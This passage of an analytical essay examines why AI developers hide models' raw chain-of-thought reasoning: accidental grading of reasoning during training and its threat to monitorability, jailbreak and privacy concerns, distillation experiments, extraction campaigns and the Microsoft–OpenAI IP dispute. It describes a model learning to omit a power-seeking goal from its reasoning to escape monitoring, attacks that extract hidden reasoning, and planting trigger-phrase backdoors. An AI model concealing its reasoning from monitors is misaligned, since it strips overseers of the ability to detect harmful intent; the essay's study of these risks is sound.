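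The AI safety organization Redwood Research read an early draft and mostly agreed. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* estimates that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the news would otherwise have caused. (Redwood puts the affected share for GPT-5.4 Thinking at 1.5%, well above the figure in the news report. I don't know which is right.)

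Redwood is still concerned that the tests could miss a small effect. Even two graders that can't see the reasoning might disagree on 3% of cases if their instructions differ slightly, so OpenAI's comparison would not reveal an effect on 1% of cases. Redwood guesses that the training run might have come to ten trillion tokens. If 1.5% of that was affected, and the reasoning changed the score in 1% of those cases, training would have rewarded or penalized the reasoning in 1.5 billion tokens.

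Redwood also describes a scenario that OpenAI's evidence doesn't rule out. Suppose the model mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader penalized only those. That would be about 15 attempts per million in the whole run (Redwood's figure is ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error). The model could then learn to leave out the goal without changing the rest of its reasoning or its monitorability score. Redwood thinks there is about a 3% chance that the grading made the models suppress something like this. Even then, it expects the reasoning would probably still reveal an actual attempt to cause harm.

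Redwood couldn't narrow this down much further without knowing how much reinforcement learning OpenAI had done, a figure OpenAI treats as commercially sensitive. Outsiders therefore needed a fact about OpenAI's training methods to judge whether the reasoning text could be trusted. Redwood adds that the published evidence would not convince someone who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

Anthropic has made similar mistakes, on a larger scale. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed the reasoning to the reward signal in about 8% of the training episodes of Claude Mythos Preview. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. Redwood thinks checking 100 random samples would probably have caught the error, and at 8% the chance of missing it would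 indeed be only about 1 in 4,000. At OpenAI's 0.3%, though, the same check would find nothing about three times out of four, so a developer needs something more systematic. OpenAI now has software that scans the inputs to its reward process for reasoning text.

In that piece, written before OpenAI's disclosure, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of such training. Redwood follows this subject closely and had heard from people about OpenAI's efforts, but it still couldn't tell from outside whether the training had been avoided.

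The developers hid the raw reasoning of all these models from customers. This did not prevent the accidental grading, which came from errors in the training software rather than a wish to make the text presentable. Redwood suspects that other influences matter more than the accidental grading. Training on answers can also change how a model reasons, and models trained on the outputs of older ones may pick up their habits.

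OpenAI now expects the reasoning to become less useful for monitoring anyway. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports on two rough indicators, how much a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control the reasoning it writes. Base models that predict text better can do more without written reasoning, and so can models with certain design changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning. Both developments make monitoring harder, whoever can see the text. If OpenAI is right, monitoring will become a weaker reason for hiding the reasoning as models improve.

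### Harmful content, jailbreaks and private information

The other safety reasons are simpler. Most of them don't depend on training at all.

A model's reasoning can contain harmful content that its answer leaves out, because the model may work through a dangerous answer before declining to give it. This is a good reason to filter the displayed reasoning, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but a weaker reason to hide reasoning about a sum or a software bug. Anthropic expected to encrypt parts of the text only rarely. The release of gpt-oss doesn't refute the concern, because a stronger model's reasoning could contain more dangerous material. OpenAI tested versions of the larger gpt-oss model that it had trained for misuse and found that even these fell short of its threshold for high risk in biology, chemistry and cyberattacks.

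**Help for attackers.** Anthropic warned in 2025 that people might use visible reasoning to work out better jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. The concern is plausible, particularly for a model that reasons about its rules explicitly, because an attacker might see which rule had blocked a request and rephrase it. OpenAI taught o1 its safety rules and how to reason about them, and o1-preview gave safe replies to 93% of a set of difficult harmful prompts, compared with 71% for GPT-4o. (It is not obvious how this training fits with OpenAI's promise not to train policy compliance into the chain of thought.) The concern hardly matters for open-weight models, because an attacker who has the model can retrain it to drop its rules.

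**Hidden instructions.** Raw reasoning can show end users a company's private instructions, and it could also show the company OpenAI's instructions. The *Model Spec* says that OpenAI may add messages the company might not know about. Keeping those messages private would be a plausible reason to hide raw reasoning from companies, but OpenAI hasn't given it as one.

**Private information.** *Preserved thinking*, a 2026 Anthropic support article, notes that reasoning can contain private information and that encryption keeps it hidden if somebody shares or leaks a transcript. On several recent models, only the account that created the reasoning, or a linked account, can send it back for Claude to use. These measures protect customers against third parties, but privacy is a weak reason to stop a customer from reading the reasoning about data it supplied itself.

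**Copies without safeguards.** Anthropic's main reason for the encryption in 2026 is to prevent distillation, which it presents partly as a safety matter. A model trained on Claude's reasoning could acquire some of Claude's abilities without the safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks and weapons development. Anthropic had already described its summaries as a way of "preventing misuse". Filtering out harmful content would not prevent distillation, because copiers want the ordinary reasoning about mathematics or code. A contract might help, because a partner or auditor can promise not to train on what it reads. The risk depends on how much ability another model can pick up from the text.

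## How much could a competitor learn from the reasoning?

OpenAI named competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding o1's chain of thought but did not elaborate. The worry is mostly about distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on text generated by a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own large models to sell smaller and cheaper versions. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) traces distillation back to 2015 and its use with written reasoning to 2023, the year before o1.

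### How distillation works

Researchers call the model that supplies the text the teacher and the model that learns from it the student. The basic procedure is short:

1. Collect a set of questions, preferably ones the student often gets wrong.
2. Put each question to the teacher and record everything it writes, the reasoning as well as the answer.
3. Discard responses that are damaged or badly formatted.
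4. Train the student to reproduce the teacher's text, token by token, when it gets the same question.
5. Test the student on questions that were not in the set.

Step 4 works by lowering a number called the loss. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, give the usual form:

L = −Σᵢ Σₜ log P(rᵢ,ₜ | qᵢ, rᵢ,₁, …, rᵢ,ₜ₋₁)

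Here qᵢ is the i-th question, rᵢ,ₜ is the t-th token of the teacher's response, and P is the probability that the student gives to that token after the question and the teacher's earlier tokens. A token adds 0.01 to the loss if the student gives it a probability of 0.99, and 3.0 if the student gives it 0.05. Training therefore changes the student most where the teacher wrote something the student would probably not have written.

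Every token in the teacher's response adds one term to this sum, so long responses supply far more training material. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) uses a school problem about vectors. Given a = (1, 2) and b = (−3, 2), the task is to find the k for which ka + b is parallel to a − 3b, meaning that it points in the same or the opposite direction. The two vectors are (k − 3, 2k + 2) and (10, −4), which are parallel when −4(k − 3) = 10(2k + 2), so k = −1/3.

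| What the student learns from | Tokens per question | Tokens from 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| The bare result, k = −1/3 | About 6 | 60,000 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answer, with brief working | About 200 | 2 million |
| A typical GPT-5.4 mini reasoning summary | 592 | 6 million |
| Average raw reasoning from DeepSeek's R1 | 6,131 | 61 million |

The top two counts are estimates for this problem, and the other two are typical lengths over many questions. The raw reasoning has about a thousand times as many tokens as the bare result. This ratio overstates the reasoning's value, because the student could have predicted many of those tokens. But the raw reasoning breaks the problem into steps small enough to learn, while a student that trains on the bare result has to get from the question to −1/3 without writing anything down.

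### Experiments with full reasoning

DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models and released them with it. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) wanted to know how few examples would be enough. They collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write reasoning and an answer for each. They then removed every question that either of two ordinary Qwen models could solve and picked 1,000 of the rest, spread over 50 subjects, favoring those with long reasoning. Training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on these took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

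The scores below are percentages of correct answers. MATH500 is a set of competition problems, and GPQA Diamond consists of 198 doctoral-level science questions.

| Model | Examples of reasoning used | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the starting point for s1 | None | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1-32B | 1,000 from Gemini | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, its teacher | Unknown | 60.0 | Not tested | Not tested |
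| R1-distill | 800,000 from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| R1, its teacher | Far more than 800,000 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| OpenAI's o1-preview | Unknown | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |

s1 finished one problem behind its teacher on the AIME, which has only 30 problems. Some of its score came from software that adds the word "Wait" when the model would otherwise stop reasoning too early. Without that software it scored 50.0%, still above o1-preview, whose reasoning OpenAI was hiding.

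The student improved even though only 53.6% of the answers in the set were correct. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reasonably concludes that the ability to reason was already latent in the Qwen model, and the examples brought it out. The science scores fit this explanation, since s1 stayed almost 14 points behind o1-preview on GPQA, where a model needs knowledge as well as method. The student's improvement therefore does not show that a thousand examples contain most of what Gemini could do.

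The choice of examples also mattered. A thousand picked at random gave much worse results than the chosen thousand, and using all 59,000 gave no substantial gain. A later version, s1.1, did better. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), it learned from R1's reasoning instead of Gemini's. A competitor therefore has reason to learn from the best model it can get access to.

### Full reasoning, summaries or answers alone

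Testing whether hiding the reasoning protects anything requires comparing what a student model learns with and without it. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison using R1, whose raw reasoning anyone can read. They trained two small models on 10,000 questions, using R1's answers alone, its answers with a summary of the reasoning, or its answers with the full reasoning. The summaries imitated the length and style of GPT-5.4 mini's summaries. JEEBench is a set of hard questions in physics, chemistry and mathematics.

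| Training material | Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH500 | Qwen-2.5-7B, JEEBench | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | Llama-3.1-8B, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 28.3 | 42.1 | 16.6 |
| Answers | 61.0 | 21.6 | 44.0 | 17.2 |
| Summaries and answers | 63.0 | 24.0 | 45.8 | 18.2 |
| Full reasoning and answers | 72.2 | 43.7 | 59.6 | 23.8 |

Full reasoning was the best material in every column, often by a wide margin. Answers and summaries helped Llama slightly and made Qwen worse. Qwen gained almost nothing on MATH500 even from full reasoning. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's developers having tuned it for that test. On a programming test, full reasoning raised Qwen's score by about four points but lowered Llama's by about three.

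Showing part of the reasoning may teach a student less than showing none. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) reports an experiment with agents that carry out tasks on websites. Students trained on the teacher's full reasoning completed 41.5% of the tasks, and those trained only on its actions completed 33.6%. Cutting off each passage of reasoning after 500 characters lowered success to 31.0%, and after 250 characters to 26.8%, probably because the students learned to stop in the middle of a thought. Success was lowest, at 24.4%, when the teacher was allowed to think for longer. The researchers suspect that the teacher then kept more of its reasoning out of the visible text.

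These results favor the present arrangement, in which most developers show customers summaries and withhold the full reasoning. Qwen scored 1.6% on JEEBench after training with real summaries from GPT-5.4 mini, compared with 27.6% after training on the answers alone. With a score that low, it seems more likely that the model stopped answering properly than that it lost knowledge, but either way the summaries were useless as direct training material.

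A competitor can generate substitute reasoning from a model's answers and summaries and train on that. Zhang and colleagues did this with GPT-5.4 mini's outputs, and the Qwen model they trained reached 43.7% on JEEBench. Collecting the material from OpenAI cost $173. The substitute doesn't have to resemble the original model's reasoning. *TraceForge* (2026), which applies the idea to answers from Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, aims for useful training text rather than a copy. The method doesn't always work. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* cites a study in which telling a model to justify a given answer produced worse training material.

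Zhang and colleagues conclude that hiding the reasoning doesn't protect it, but their figures suggest that it gives partial protection. Qwen also scored 43.7% on JEEBench when it learned from R1's reasoning alone, which is free, so the answers from GPT-5.4 mini added nothing on that test. They added about four points on MATH500. R1 is roughly as good as GPT-5.4 mini, and the researchers expect substitutes to help most when the hidden model is much stronger than any model whose reasoning the competitor can read. When a weak model wrote substitutes for R1's reasoning, Qwen scored 36.3% on JEEBench, compared with 24.0% from summaries and answers and 43.7% from R1's actual reasoning.

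### What the student does not learn

Training a student model to write like R1 does not reveal how DeepSeek made R1. *DeepSeek-R1* contains much that nobody could recover from R1's reasoning. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to score reasoning tasks, because models learn to exploit such scorers in long training runs. In the last stage of training, it used rewards based on human preferences for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because using them for longer led to the same problem. A competitor without this knowledge would have to learn it through its own experiments, and each failed run costs money.

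The loss also tends to keep the student from surpassing its teacher, because it rewards the student only for giving the teacher's tokens a high probability, not for finding a better answer. R1-distill scored below R1 on all three tests. A student can surpass its teacher if its developer trains it further, for instance by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, but that requires the methods and computing power that distillation was supposed to make unnecessary.

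OpenAI's o1 could still help other developers improve their models even though its reasoning was hidden. In November 2024, a group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 of its answers to improve one of Alibaba's models, according to a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published by NDTV as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. The group also warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

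### Reasoning that is readable but hard to learn from

A developer could in principle show customers its model's reasoning and spoil it as training material. Earlier attempts changed how the teacher picks its tokens, or retrained its last layer, and tended to make the teacher less accurate or its text unnatural. Ma and colleagues left the teacher alone and rewrote its text afterwards:

1. The teacher, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, writes its reasoning and answer.
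2. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, rewrites the reasoning according to a fixed instruction. The answer has to stay correct and the text has to make sense.
3. To find a good instruction, another model proposes several candidates. The researchers train small stand-in students on text rewritten under each one.
4. They score each instruction by how far the students' accuracy falls compared with students that learned from the original text, and ask for new candidates based on the scores.

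The best instruction cut student accuracy by up to 61.3%, to below 20% on both GSM8K and a harder mathematics test. Students that paraphrased the text before training on it did even worse. The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on the harder test, because the rewriting model corrected some of the teacher's mistakes.

That last result probably wouldn't carry over to a commercial model. The rewriter was much stronger than the teacher, and a company can't easily find a much stronger rewriter for its best model. The students were also very small, at 1 to 3 billion parameters, although the effect grew with more capable ones. Zhang and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a competitor can discard the spoiled reasoning and work from the answers.

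Rewriting would also make the reasoning less useful to honest readers. A customer who wants to know why a prompt failed would be reading text that the developer had chosen because it is a bad guide to solving problems. The same group also proposes a method that interferes much less, which is to plant a secret association in a tenth of the responses so that a model trained on them reacts to a trigger phrase. Twenty questions were enough to identify at least 99% of the models trained on those responses, with a false alarm rate of at most 2%. This wouldn't prevent copying, but it would give a developer evidence to use in court.

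Developers also try to detect distillation as it happens. Anthropic has software that searches for patterns of extraction, including attempts to get Claude to write out its reasoning, and shares what it learns with other companies. Google uses defenses that can make student models perform worse. The American security agencies want companies to go further. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists their suggestions, which include limiting the depth of the reasoning, introducing inconsistencies of style, and switching suspected users to a weaker model without telling them. But signs of suspicious use, such as requests at all hours and new accounts that immediately reach their limits, could also come from an honest company running an automated process, which would then pay for worse answers with no way of knowing.

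None of these measures is completely secure, and neither is hiding the reasoning. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz et al., 2026) reported that hidden reasoning could be exposed at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

### The accusations

Google and Anthropic published accounts of organized extraction within two weeks of each other in February 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, apparently to reproduce its abilities in languages other than English. Google noticed the campaign as it happened and says it protected the reasoning. It blamed companies and researchers around the world for such attempts and didn't single out China.

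According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese developers together had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What it wanted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning on many kinds of task; grades for other models' work |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning by agents, coding, image understanding; later, Claude's own reasoning text |
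| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools |

MiniMax accounts for nearly four-fifths of the total traffic, and Anthropic accuses it of copying how Claude codes and uses tools. Hiding the chain of thought does little to prevent this, because the code and tool calls are part of the visible output. It also doesn't stop a developer from using Claude as a grader, as DeepSeek allegedly did to get rewards for reinforcement learning. Only some of the DeepSeek and Moonshot traffic directly concerns hidden reasoning. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, and Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

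Even so, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are 150 times as many as s1 needed. Anthropic says it has high confidence that the companies ran the campaigns, based on network addresses, account data and reports from partners, but outsiders can't check that evidence from its post. None of the three companies had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a committee of the US House of Representatives that month, according to Just Security, an online journal on law and national security.

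Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, took up the accusations in an April memo. He wrote that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). He added that the copies lack the full capabilities of the originals (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026).

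On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI made the most detailed charge in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list of accused companies, said the six had extracted billions of tokens since late 2024, and called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development rather than a supplement. They also said the Chinese government likely knew.

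The dates in the agencies' case against DeepSeek don't fit. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, before Claude 3.7 Sonnet and most of the others on the list, so those models can only have contributed to later versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, also on the list, came out in September 2025, after the period the agencies give. The listed models that existed before R1 belong to the GPT-4 family, which had no hidden chain of thought, and o1, which did have one, is not on the list. The advisory may well be right that DeepSeek trained on American output, but it gives no evidence that the original R1 learned its reasoning from a hidden chain of thought.

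The list for Moonshot is odd in a different way, because it includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had released for anyone to download, with its raw reasoning visible.

*Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026) reports that China's embassy in Washington called the accusations a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry". The companies did not immediately comment. An American official whom Reuters did not name said Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in Chengdu in July, before the advisory. According to the official, they also said they were open to acting against outright theft, but promised nothing specific.

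The Chinese officials are right that the technique is standard, and Reuters notes that it is not illegal. But the American complaint is about fraudulent accounts and broken terms of service, so defending the technique doesn't answer it. American companies have used the technique too. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that Elon Musk admitted in court to using OpenAI's output to train xAI's models.

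### How much of the gap does distillation explain?

Nobody outside the Chinese companies can answer this well. An American official told Reuters that Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic's position is somewhere between the two, that the advances depend "in significant part" on American models. All of them have an interest in the answer. Anthropic supports restrictions on chip exports to China, and argues in the same post that fast Chinese progress would look like evidence that the restrictions don't work if people didn't know about the distillation.

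The number of exchanges doesn't show how much a company gained from the text it collected. The best evidence would be a comparison between two versions of the same model, one trained with the American text and one without, and only the Chinese developers could make it. The public experiments give some support to each side. In s1, a tiny amount of borrowed reasoning more than doubled a Qwen model's score on a hard exam. But the training brought out abilities the model already had, and Alibaba had to build that model first. R1-Zero made an even larger gain on the same exam through reinforcement learning, with no reasoning from a teacher model in that stage.

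### How good is the competitive reason?

The risk that competitors will learn from raw reasoning is a good reason not to publish it. Student models learned much more from full reasoning than from answers in most of the tests above, and far more than from summaries. But hiding the reasoning gives only partial protection. Z.AI allegedly used billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, whose raw reasoning is hidden, to improve its own models' reasoning. The experiments suggest that Z.AI would have learned more from the raw text, but they used student models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, so they are a weak guide to what a company with a strong model of its own would gain.

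Hiding a model's reasoning is worth more the further the model is ahead of open-weight models. A competitor has little need for GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning if it can download an equally good model and read all of that model's reasoning. OpenAI kept o1's reasoning secret, but four months later anyone could read the reasoning of R1, which was about as good at mathematics. Secrecy is worth more for the strongest models of late 2026, because the best open-weight models are some months behind them, but its value falls with every open release.

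This argument for secrecy also applies only to readers who would train a model on the text. It doesn't explain why a hospital or a bank shouldn't read the reasoning it pays for, except that a developer can't easily tell such customers from a rival using a false name. If the raw text were on open sale, looking for unusually heavy use would not solve that problem, because the 59,000 responses from which Muennighoff and colleagues chose their thousand are fewer than many ordinary business customers request in a month.

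## What did Microsoft ask OpenAI for, and what came of it?

Microsoft had a better claim to information about o1 than an ordinary customer. It had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI by early 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026), and its contract gave it rights to OpenAI's intellectual property. When o1 came out, the head of Microsoft's AI division wanted to know how OpenAI had made the model reason. Most of what outsiders know about the dispute comes from anonymous sources, and much of it comes from one side.

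### What Microsoft's money bought

GeekWire reconstructed Microsoft's investments from more than 200 documents, many of them exhibits in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019 in exchange for exclusive cloud computing rights and a commercial license to OpenAI's technology. It committed up to $2 billion more in March 2021 and another $10 billion in January 2023. It also got a veto over major OpenAI decisions, such as a change in corporate structure.

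Microsoft's rights under the license would end if OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), OpenAI's stated goal. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's 2019 announcement that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies". The companies added a second test in 2023, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, which summarizes reporting by The Information, an American technology news site. OpenAI's board could also end Microsoft's exclusive rights by determining that OpenAI's AI was capable of earning the maximum profits due to investors, of which Microsoft's share was then $92 billion.

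The 36-page contract from 2019 became public as an exhibit in Musk's trial, according to Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*. It defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". But it doesn't show what Microsoft was entitled to know about o1, because the companies changed the terms in 2023 and outsiders don't know the wording that applied in autumn 2024.

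In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, to run a new division called Microsoft AI. Wenxuecity (2025), a Chinese-language news site, explains that Microsoft's board had become nervous about depending on OpenAI after OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then rehired him. According to Investing.com's *Microsoft's AI unit aims for self-sufficiency, develops new models* (2025), Suleyman was to look after the partnership, in which the companies share research and development information, and to make Microsoft less reliant on OpenAI. Anything he learned through the partnership would help him reduce that reliance.

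Some people at OpenAI disliked this arrangement from the start. Semafor's *Microsoft's star AI chief peers into OpenAI's code, highlighting an unusual rivalry* (June 2024) reported that Suleyman had been looking at the secret algorithms behind models such as GPT-4. People at both companies told Semafor that Microsoft's rights covered products OpenAI had launched, but not experimental research far from release. In practice, Microsoft often saw new technology early because its engineers helped build and run the computers behind it. The article added that OpenAI could hold back its newest research if relations worsened.

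### The video call

On a video call with senior leaders of both companies in autumn 2024, shortly after the o1 preview came out, Suleyman wanted OpenAI's staff to explain how the model worked. He was "peeved" that OpenAI wasn't providing documentation of how it had programmed o1 to think about a question before answering. The Information reported this in March 2025, citing someone on the call and "two other Microsoft employees" briefed on it.

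That is good enough evidence that Suleyman asked and didn't like the response, but it is weaker evidence for anything beyond that. The two people who heard about the call secondhand may have heard about it from the same person. The word "other" suggests that the witness worked for Microsoft too, so the whole account may come from Microsoft's side.

Suleyman was asking for o1's training methods, the kind of information DeepSeek later published for R1. With it, Microsoft's engineers could have tried to train a reasoning model in the same way. The Information described chain of thought as a "key ingredient in the secret recipe of any AI model", using the same name for the method as for the text it produces, and later accounts confused the two.

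Microsoft's researchers had already trained a family of small models, called Phi, on text that OpenAI's models wrote for the purpose. According to Wenxuecity, these models performed nearly as well as OpenAI's at a fraction of the cost. Under Suleyman, the Phi team tried the same approach on much larger models. At least three training runs, each costing millions of dollars, produced models that made things up too often and gave concise answers less reliably than OpenAI's. Suleyman and his deputy, Karén Simonyan, blamed the AI-written training data. Sébastien Bubeck, who led the Phi research, blamed the later stages of training, and left for OpenAI in October 2024. If Bubeck was right, Microsoft was short of the kind of knowledge Suleyman was asking for.

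OpenAI's version of the call is not public. The closest thing to it is an October 2024 New York Times report, quoted in Thurrott's *New Report Details Growing Pains of Microsoft's Partnership With OpenAI*. Some OpenAI staff complained that Suleyman had yelled at an OpenAI employee on a recent video call because he thought the company was delivering new technology too slowly, according to two people familiar with the call. The timing and general subject fit, but the quoted passage doesn't mention o1 or documentation, so it may have been a different call. Others at OpenAI objected that Microsoft's engineers had downloaded important software without following the agreed procedure. That would help explain why OpenAI was wary, though nobody has linked it to the missing documents.

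An unnamed source in Windows Central's *Microsoft reportedly lacks the know-how to fully leverage OpenAI's tech*, from mid-2025, gives a more general account that is more favorable to OpenAI. The source said OpenAI was frustrated by Microsoft's constant requests for help understanding technology it already had rights to, and that Microsoft didn't know what questions to ask. But the source also said OpenAI only had to share finished products, and could share them so late that Microsoft would struggle to build anything on them in time. If this is accurate, OpenAI may have kept to the contract while giving Microsoft little it could use.

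Nobody has reported whether the documents arrived later.

### What the retellings added

Gizmodo's *Microsoft's Relationship With OpenAI Is Not Looking Good* quotes the passage about the call but introduces it by saying OpenAI had been "unwilling to turn over" the documentation. The passage says only that OpenAI "wasn't providing" it. OpenAI may well have been unwilling, but it could also have been slow, or had no such documentation ready.

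Wenxuecity goes further, saying the call ended early because OpenAI had failed to honor the contract's technical transparency terms. The Information's account of the call, which opens its article, mentions neither an early end nor such terms, and neither does Investing.com's summary of the article. Wenxuecity doesn't attribute the claim to anyone, so it is best treated as embellishment unless a better source turns up.

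The Decoder, summarizing The Information, reports that Suleyman complained for weeks that OpenAI was not meeting its contractual obligations, and said so directly to Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. This is an accusation by one party to the contract, and no court is known to have ruled on it. Without the contract's wording, outsiders can't judge whether Suleyman was right.

Wenxuecity also reports that OpenAI did not let Microsoft see o1's chain of thought, and that this made it hard for Suleyman's team to reproduce the model's abilities. Taken literally, this refers to the reasoning text itself, so it could describe a separate restriction, or it could be a garbled version of the complaint about documentation. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through Azure, its cloud service, so its own servers were presumably generating o1's raw reasoning. Nobody has reported whether its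 researchers had permission to read it.

### The terms of October 2025

The companies first published a definition of the disputed material a year after the call. They signed a new agreement as part of OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation, which needed Microsoft's approval. OpenAI's *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (2025) lists the main terms. Microsoft's rights to models and products run through 2032 and include models developed after AGI. Its rights to research IP, defined as "the confidential methods used in the development of models and systems", last until an independent panel of experts verifies that OpenAI has achieved AGI, or through 2030, whichever comes first.

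OpenAI also lists what research IP does not include: model architecture, model weights, inference code, finetuning code, and anything to do with data center hardware and software. Microsoft keeps its rights to all of these. In the case of o1, the division would look roughly like this:

| Part of o1 | Research IP? | What Microsoft could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers that the model learned in training | No | Run o1, or train it further |
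| Architecture, the design of the network | No | Build an untrained network of the same design |
| Inference code, the software that runs the model | No | Serve o1 to customers |
| Finetuning code, the software for adapting a trained model | No | Adapt o1 to a particular task |
| The scoring rules, the choice of problems and the order of the training stages | Yes, if confidential | Train a different model to reason in a similar way |
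| Versions of o1 that OpenAI kept for internal use or research | Yes | Study them or build on them |
| Raw reasoning | Not mentioned | Look for errors, or train another model on it |

The last row matters less than it seems, because anyone with the weights and the inference code can put a question to o1 and record everything it writes. Microsoft would still need permission to use the text for its own purposes, but it wouldn't need OpenAI to hand over any files. On these terms, Microsoft could probably access the reasoning text more easily, and for longer, than the methods Suleyman had asked about.

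The boundary between research IP and finetuning code is less clear than the list suggests. Many engineers would call the reinforcement learning that produced o1 a form of finetuning. If "finetuning code" covers the software for this stage, Microsoft could see how OpenAI calculated the rewards. If it covers only the tools for adapting a finished model, the rewards are research IP. Even the full code would omit much, such as failed experiments and the reasons for choosing particular settings. OpenAI puts training data in neither category. These terms come from a public summary, and the contract may well be more precise.

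The October definition doesn't directly show whether OpenAI owed Microsoft the documents in 2024, because it was new. OpenAI wrote that the research rights "will remain", which implies that Microsoft already had some. But Semafor's sources said in 2024 that Microsoft had no right to see secret research. Both could be true if Microsoft's right to a method began when OpenAI launched a product that used it. OpenAI had launched o1, at least as a preview, by the time of the call, so on that reading Suleyman had a strong case for learning how it worked.

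Even then, a right to use a method may not oblige the other company to write it down. Patents differ because an inventor has to publish a description to get one. A license to a confidential method is worth little unless the licensor also explains the method, and outsiders would most need to know how much explanation the contract required. Windows Central's source seems to describe a partner with wide rights but no clear entitlement to explanations.

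Another October term suggests the companies expected Microsoft to use what it learned. Microsoft may now pursue AGI alone or with others. If it uses OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before anyone has declared AGI, its models are subject to limits on computing power, though OpenAI describes those limits as significantly larger than the systems used to train today's leading models.

### The terms of April 2026

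In February 2026 Microsoft published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that their intellectual property relationship "continues unchanged". The companies changed the relationship two months later, and OpenAI's *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (2026) states that Microsoft keeps a license to OpenAI's intellectual property "for models and products through 2032", but that the license is no longer exclusive. It doesn't mention research IP.

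The research provision may have stayed as it was, with OpenAI listing only the main points of the amended agreement. However, the list includes several things that did not change, such as the 2032 date and Microsoft's position as a major shareholder, so one might expect the research rights to appear if they had survived. Alternatively, Microsoft may have given up those rights. It was about to present its own reasoning models and may have cared less about OpenAI's methods than it had in 2024. The announcement is too short to show which explanation is right.

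OpenAI will now pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and The Verge, a technology news site, both take this to mean that the AGI clause is no longer in force, although the phrase strictly applies only to the payments. If they are right, a verdict by the expert panel can no longer end Microsoft's research rights, and any rights it still has would presumably run to the end of 2030.

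The question now matters little for o1, because the basic approach to training reasoning models is no longer secret. It matters more for OpenAI's newer models. Under the announced terms, Microsoft can run and sell them for another six years but may have no right to learn how OpenAI trained them.

### MAI-Thinking-1

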